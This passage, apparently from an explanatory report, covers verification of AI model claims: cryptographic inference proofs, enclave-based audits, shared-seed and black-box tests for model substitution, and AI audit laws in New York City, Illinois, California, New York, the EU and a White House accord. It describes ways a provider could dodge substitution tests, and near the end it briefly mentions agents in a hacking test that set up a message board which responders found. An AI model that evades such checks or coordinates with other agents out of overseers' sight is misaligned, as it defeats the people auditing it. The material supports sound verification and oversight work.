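Proofs have since become practical for much larger models. Most systems for these models use a procedure called sumcheck, which the survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains. A language model's calculations consist mainly of very long sums. In each round of sumcheck, the checker sends a random number, the prover answers with a simple polynomial, and the number of remaining terms halves, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A prover who lies about the total will almost certainly fail the check.

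The survey includes zkLLM, a 2024 system that proved a pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a newer system that handles 32 billion parameters and compares it with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

| System | Model's parameters | Reported speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 1 token in 46 minutes | Yes |
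| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 tokens per second | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 tokens per second | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | about 111 tokens per second | Yes |

These speeds come from different hardware, security levels and input lengths, so they are more useful for seeing the trend than for ranking the systems. Proofs can still be slow on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens for GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads.

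Sable takes 92.5 seconds and about 6.4 cents' worth of GPU time to produce a proof for a sequence of 4,096 tokens. At that rate, a developer could prove 198 answers of this length in about five hours for $13. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof for one sequence is 135 MiB, and an auditor can check it in 19 seconds on a single processor core.

But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one leaks a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal secret weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but by default it checks only one token, the most likely one to follow a 1,024-token text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. This account comes from Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve.

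Both systems prove the output of a modified model that calculates with whole numbers, because an exact proof can't allow for the rounding differences of normal hardware. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3 percent of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. A proven score still describes the modified model, so it applies to the model customers use only if the developer serves them that version.

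Other researchers save time by checking only part of the model's calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to all the model's intermediate values but reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The checker gets weaker assurance because most of the calculation is not revealed.

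### Hardware that certifies what it ran

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the program inside it and signs the hash with a secret key that never leaves the chip. If Lena's lender scored her in an enclave, she could receive a signed certificate that a program with a certain hash had turned her inputs into a score of 33. She could check the signature with the chip manufacturer's public key. She wouldn't need a mathematical proof of the calculation, but she would have to trust the chip.

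Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test a secret model with secret questions:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the code that scores the answers.
2. The enclave starts from a publicly known program and creates an encryption key. The developer checks the enclave's certificate and uses the key to send in the weights. The auditor sends in the test the same way, so neither side sees the other's material.
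3. The enclave runs the test. It publishes only the overall result, with a certificate that ties it to the hashes of the model, questions and code.
4. When customers use the model later, an enclave confirms that the weights have the same hash and certifies each reply.

The last step addresses model substitution directly and would give an AAL-2 auditor evidence that the audited model is the one in use.

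The researchers tested the design by running Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Nitro Enclaves have no GPU and limited memory, so the researchers compressed the weights to four bits each. The table compares the enclave with an ordinary processor running the same compressed model and with a GPU running the 16-bit version.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
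|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 51.4 percent | 52.6 percent | 58.9 percent |

The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's own figure of 21.7 is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's. Most of the enclave's extra cost comes from the lack of a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a GPU to cost as little as five times the normal price.

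Compression probably explains most of the loss in accuracy, since the ordinary processor's result is close to the enclave's. An enclave can certify that the compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. A developer that tests the compressed model and sells the original still has to show that the result applies to the original.

Everyone involved must trust the hardware vendor, which in this trial was also the cloud provider. Researchers have found ways to attack several types of enclave, including by manipulating memory. Running the test on chips from several vendors makes a false result less likely, because people can choose which certificate to believe. But it also puts the weights and questions in more places, and a break in any one enclave could leak them.

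### Allowing for rounding differences

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can rerun it and compare the replies. But rounding differences can change the reply even if the company ran the same model, as they do in benchmarks, so a different reply doesn't show that the company changed the model.

One solution is to make the server repeat its calculations exactly, as a fix from Thinking Machines does. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted this approach. But it helps only an auditor who has the same hardware and software as the company.

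*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tolerates small differences instead. Many servers choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the highest total. If the company and the auditor start from the same seed, they get the same random numbers. Suppose the auditor calculates totals of 2.30 for "know", 2.28 for "have" and 1.10 for "eat". If the company's reply contains "have", its total is 0.02 below the highest, a gap that rounding could easily explain. If the reply contains "eat", the gap is 1.20, which rounding probably can't explain. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the gaps from set-ups known to be honest.

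In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest set-ups. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the original models from versions compressed to four bits. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory was harder and typically required 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the largest model, the basic method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest set-ups included different GPUs, but it could when the auditor and the company used the same hardware.

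If the company also sends a compressed record of the model's internal values, two tokens are enough to detect four-bit compression of the model. But these records don't show how the company chose its tokens. It could write any text it liked, run the correct model on that text, and submit matching records.

The shared-seed method adds almost no overhead for the company, and the auditor can process a finished reply faster than the company wrote it. The method is easiest to use on companies that host open-weight models. For a secret model, the developer would have to place a copy with a regulator or in an enclave. The method can catch accidents as well as fraud. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies and went unnoticed for weeks.

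### Testing an API from outside

Someone with only black-box access to a service can test whether its replies look like those of the model it claims to run. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect several replies to each prompt from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. They then count how often two replies have the same token in the same position.

Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match in 12 of 50 positions on average, two replies from the service match in 14, and a reply from the trusted copy matches a reply from the service in 10. The distance between the models is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both were the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. The tester repeatedly compares the trusted copy with itself to see how large a distance could arise by chance.

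With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4 percent of trials. Gao and colleagues set the false alarm rate at 5 percent. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit weights. It always detected a switch to a different model family, but it detected a switch between the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75 percent of the time. A company trying to save money would be likely to make that switch. Running two independent tests would raise the detection rate for it to about 94 percent, but would also raise the false alarm rate to almost 10 percent.

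In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Chance can't explain so many failures, because the researchers had lowered the false alarm rate to 1 percent. All of Perplexity's services failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test doesn't reveal the cause, which could be compression, a watermark or a faulty setting. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and says the researchers did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

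Outsiders have no trusted copy of a secret model to compare against, but they can use its earlier replies instead. An evaluator who tests a model before release could save ten replies to each of 25 prompts and later compare them with replies from the public service. A large difference between the two sets would suggest that the public model is not the one tested, though a changed system prompt or safety filter could also cause the difference.

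Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It found that one service's "GPT-5" differed from the real one, but warned that a pass does not prove that a service is honest. A company might recognise the test prompts and send only those to the right model, or it could disguise its replies. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its text looked as probable as the original's. A simpler statistical test based on this probability then did little better than guessing, while their shared-seed method still worked.

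### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof of a benchmark score does not show how the developer chose the model, the test or the run. Additional commitments can close some of these gaps.

| Possible problem | What the developer could commit to | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Customers get a different model | The hash of the released weights, with proofs or certificates for live replies | Swaps in replies that nobody checks |
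| The model trained on the test questions | Its final weights, before anyone writes the questions | The new questions closely resemble old ones |
| The developer ran many tests and reported the best | The settings and number of runs, before testing | Secret trial runs beforehand |
| The test doesn't measure what it claims to | Nothing that would help | The whole problem remains |

Committing to the weights before the questions exist takes much less time than proving what went into training. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 10,000 such steps would take two to four weeks. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving how well the finished model does on texts an auditor chooses, which took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion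 parameters. But that proof doesn't show which texts the model learned from.

Proofs about a model's replies also don't cover the software around the model. To prove a score on a programming test without revealing the code the model wrote, a developer would also have to prove that the code ran correctly and passed the tests. If an AI agent browses websites or uses other companies' tools, an auditor would need trustworthy records from those services too.

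A cryptographic commitment cannot make a bad test valid. A developer could prove that its model scored 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but that score would still be calculated as if the benchmark's faulty tests were correct.

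## Audits required by law

A developer does not have to prove its benchmark scores or let outsiders run its model unless a law or contract requires it. Lawmakers have started to require outside audits, first of hiring software and later of the most advanced AI models. The laws differ in who may do the audit, what the auditor may see, what records the company must keep, and what the public can read.

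New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 5 July 2023, has been in use the longest. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and the employer notifies candidates.

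### The impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups, defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If the tool selects 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, the second group's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. But *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of Local Law 144's first months, points out that the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool.

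When a tool only gives scores and leaves the selection to the employer, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone assessed. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the highest scorers, who include 12 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women, the same ratio for interviews is 0.33.

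The published summary gives the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios, so a reader can redo the division but has to accept the auditor's choice of data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the law lets an audit leave out certain historical data, such as particular time periods, as long as the summary discloses the omission. Leaving out data can change the rates and ratios.

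| Period | Group A selected | Group B selected | Group B's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 150 of 500 | 30 of 250 | 0.40 |
| July to December | 150 of 500 | 70 of 250 | 0.93 |
| Whole year | 300 of 1,000 | 100 of 500 | 0.67 |

An auditor who used only the second half of the year would publish a ratio of 0.93. A reader would learn that the first six months were missing but could not calculate the other two ratios.

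The summary also doesn't contain individual candidates' data or scores, so nobody can use it to check whether the tool scored a particular person correctly. The impact ratio doesn't measure validity, meaning how well the tool identifies good employees. A tool that picked candidates by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1.

Most employers lease their tools from a vendor, and *Null Compliance* reports that neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to the vendor's training data or the tool's internal workings. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the impact ratio itself and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. They work for Eticas, which has developed software for these audits.

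### What employers and the city did

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites and job postings of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent).

This does not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies essentially decide for themselves whether they meet this definition. Two employers can use the same model, and only the one that gives it more weight needs an audit. Other employers in the sample may have had no tool the law covers, sent their notices by email, or commissioned an audit and kept it private.

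An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Under Zhao's scheme, a claim that the employer broke the law is then undecidable.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers also had a reason to publish only good results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 may therefore decide that publishing the audit would cost more than the fine.

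The city relies on complaints to find violations, but candidates often don't know that a tool has assessed them. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, gives its main figures:

- The city received two complaints.
- It correctly routed 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls.
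- It reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The law requires both, so violations were hardest to detect among the employers who complied least.

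The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting reports that the department has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI carries out bias audits under the law, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

### Illinois requires annual audits

Illinois, California and New York have passed similar laws on developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. Of the three, only Illinois requires annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes on the Illinois bill, SB 315, of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, despite what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes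 as strong opposition by the Trump administration to state laws regulating AI developers.

The main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A model could do this by, for example, helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

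A company must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first meets the size test if that is later. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's section on risk frameworks, which requires the company to follow its own framework.

Suppose the invented developer whose model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks has a framework that forbids release once a model solves 20. The auditor would check whether staff ran the test as the framework describes and respected the limit, but doesn't have to assess whether 20 is a sensible limit. The same section bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If the model actually solved 22 tasks, the published figure of 12 could break that rule, so the auditor has a reason to check the test logs.

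The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The Act does not specify whether the auditor may run the model. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The teachers' expert in Houston could not reproduce the scores under similar conditions.

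The report must describe the audit's methods, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, any material deviations from the rules and any conflicts of interest. These requirements cover some of what Staufer and colleagues found missing from earlier evaluation reports. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can request access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too.

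The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. The audit provisions contain no such rule for the test logs, the grading code or the model version. If the developer also stops the auditor from taking copies, a later auditor may find a signed conclusion without any of the evidence behind it.

A developer that skips the audit or violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

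### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a core template. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer can comply without using outside evaluators at all. In the hacking example, the public might read that the model stayed below the limit, but nobody outside the company would have a right to see the logs.

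New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, once included a rule that would have helped much more. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.

New York's original rule on replicable test records appears not to have survived the 2026 amendments. Davis Wright Tremaine says the Illinois law closely tracks the structure of New York's amended law, and the Illinois law has no such rule. Illinois applies the same retention period to the auditor's report, which preserves one auditor's conclusions. The original New York rule would have let a different team repeat the test.

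### The EU can test a model itself

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

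The Commission could therefore run the 40 hacking tasks itself, or use different ones. The law allows these tests but doesn't require them every year, so the Commission may never examine a particular model. A regulator with few technical staff may also struggle to run them.

Developers must keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model's testing and results for the Commission. A developer based outside the EU needs a representative there, who must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. That is much longer than the Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems' logs. However, the documentation may not be detailed enough for someone to repeat the tests. The Act doesn't require developers to publish the results.

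Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments, which the president called "self-policing".

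Each company that signed the White House AI accord promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord, under which the auditor is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", though a control can work as the company intended and still be too weak.

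The quoted commitments do not cover what the auditor may see, what records the company must keep, or whether anyone will publish the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also reports that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, the companies met administration officials on 3 December 2026 and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day.

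| | Who checks | What they may see | What the company must keep | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | An auditor the developer hires each year | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The full audit report, during deployment plus five years | Framework, model reports, redacted audit report |
| California and New York | No outside auditor required | No auditor access required | In California, the full text of redacted documents for five years | Framework and model reports |
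| EU | The Commission or its experts, when needed | Documents, the model, source code | Technical documentation, including test results | No test results |
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator the company hires | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The accord probably can't replace an Illinois audit. Illinois lets a developer comply by following a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it has equivalent rules on both audits and the reporting of serious safety incidents. The accord's four commitments do not cover incident reporting.

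### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Illinois tries to limit this conflict of interest. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer can still replace an auditor who reports problems, and the audit report doesn't have to mention earlier auditors or why they left.

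The Act allows ordinary payment for services but does not define a financial interest. It is therefore unclear whether an Illinois auditor could accept free use of a developer's models, as METR did from OpenAI.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, supports outside audits but criticizes the White House accord for not defining who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope so narrow that it omits the main risks. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships, use defined criteria and undergo independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so such requirements could bring it business. Her criticism of the accord is still accurate, because the text sets none of these standards.

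AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also receive reports of misconduct. Under SB 813, introduced in California the same year, private organisations approved by the state's attorney general would certify AI models, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but if a model were certified carelessly, an injured person might find it harder to win compensation.

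A state could avoid much of the conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and charging the developer for the audit. The Illinois General Assembly already makes large developers share the cost of administering the Act, so it could fund auditors the same way. The state would need enough expertise to choose well. New York City's experience with Local Law 144 shows that an agency can struggle even to check whether an audit report exists.

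### Missing standards and false assurance

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Unlike financial auditors, AI safety auditors have few detailed standards to follow. One auditor might rerun a sample of the developer's tests while another only interviews staff and reads documents, and both could conclude that the developer had substantially complied. The signatories of the White House accord plan to develop standards together, which would give the audited companies a large role in deciding what an audit involves.

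Supporters can reply that waiting for perfect standards would leave developers unaudited, and that auditors need practice to find out which methods work. *Null Compliance* makes a similar point about New York City's law, which created a market for algorithm audits and a chance to experiment with techniques. But the researchers also found that nobody could tell whether the law was reducing discrimination. The need for practice is a reason to start early only if auditors disclose enough for others to learn from their mistakes. Illinois requires auditors to describe their methods, but developers can redact parts of that description.

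The more serious objection is that people may take a favourable audit as proof that a model is safe. An Illinois auditor can truthfully report that a developer followed its framework even if the framework is poor. The best of the twelve safety policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored only about 35 percent. A customer who reads on a developer's website that the auditor found no material deviations may never learn how little the developer had committed to.

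Desai answers that reports should clearly state their scope and limits. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels serve a similar purpose by indicating how much confidence an audit deserves. Neither helps a reader who sees only a headline, but an investor, regulator or large customer has good reason to read further.

Checking whether a company follows its own procedures can also prevent harm. Even an auditor who did not know how to build a better safety test could have used OpenAI's alert records to ask why the company's hacking test continued after responders found the agents' message board. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not pursue that question under their agreement with OpenAI. In Illinois, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, and the developer may not withhold material reasonably necessary for that assessment.
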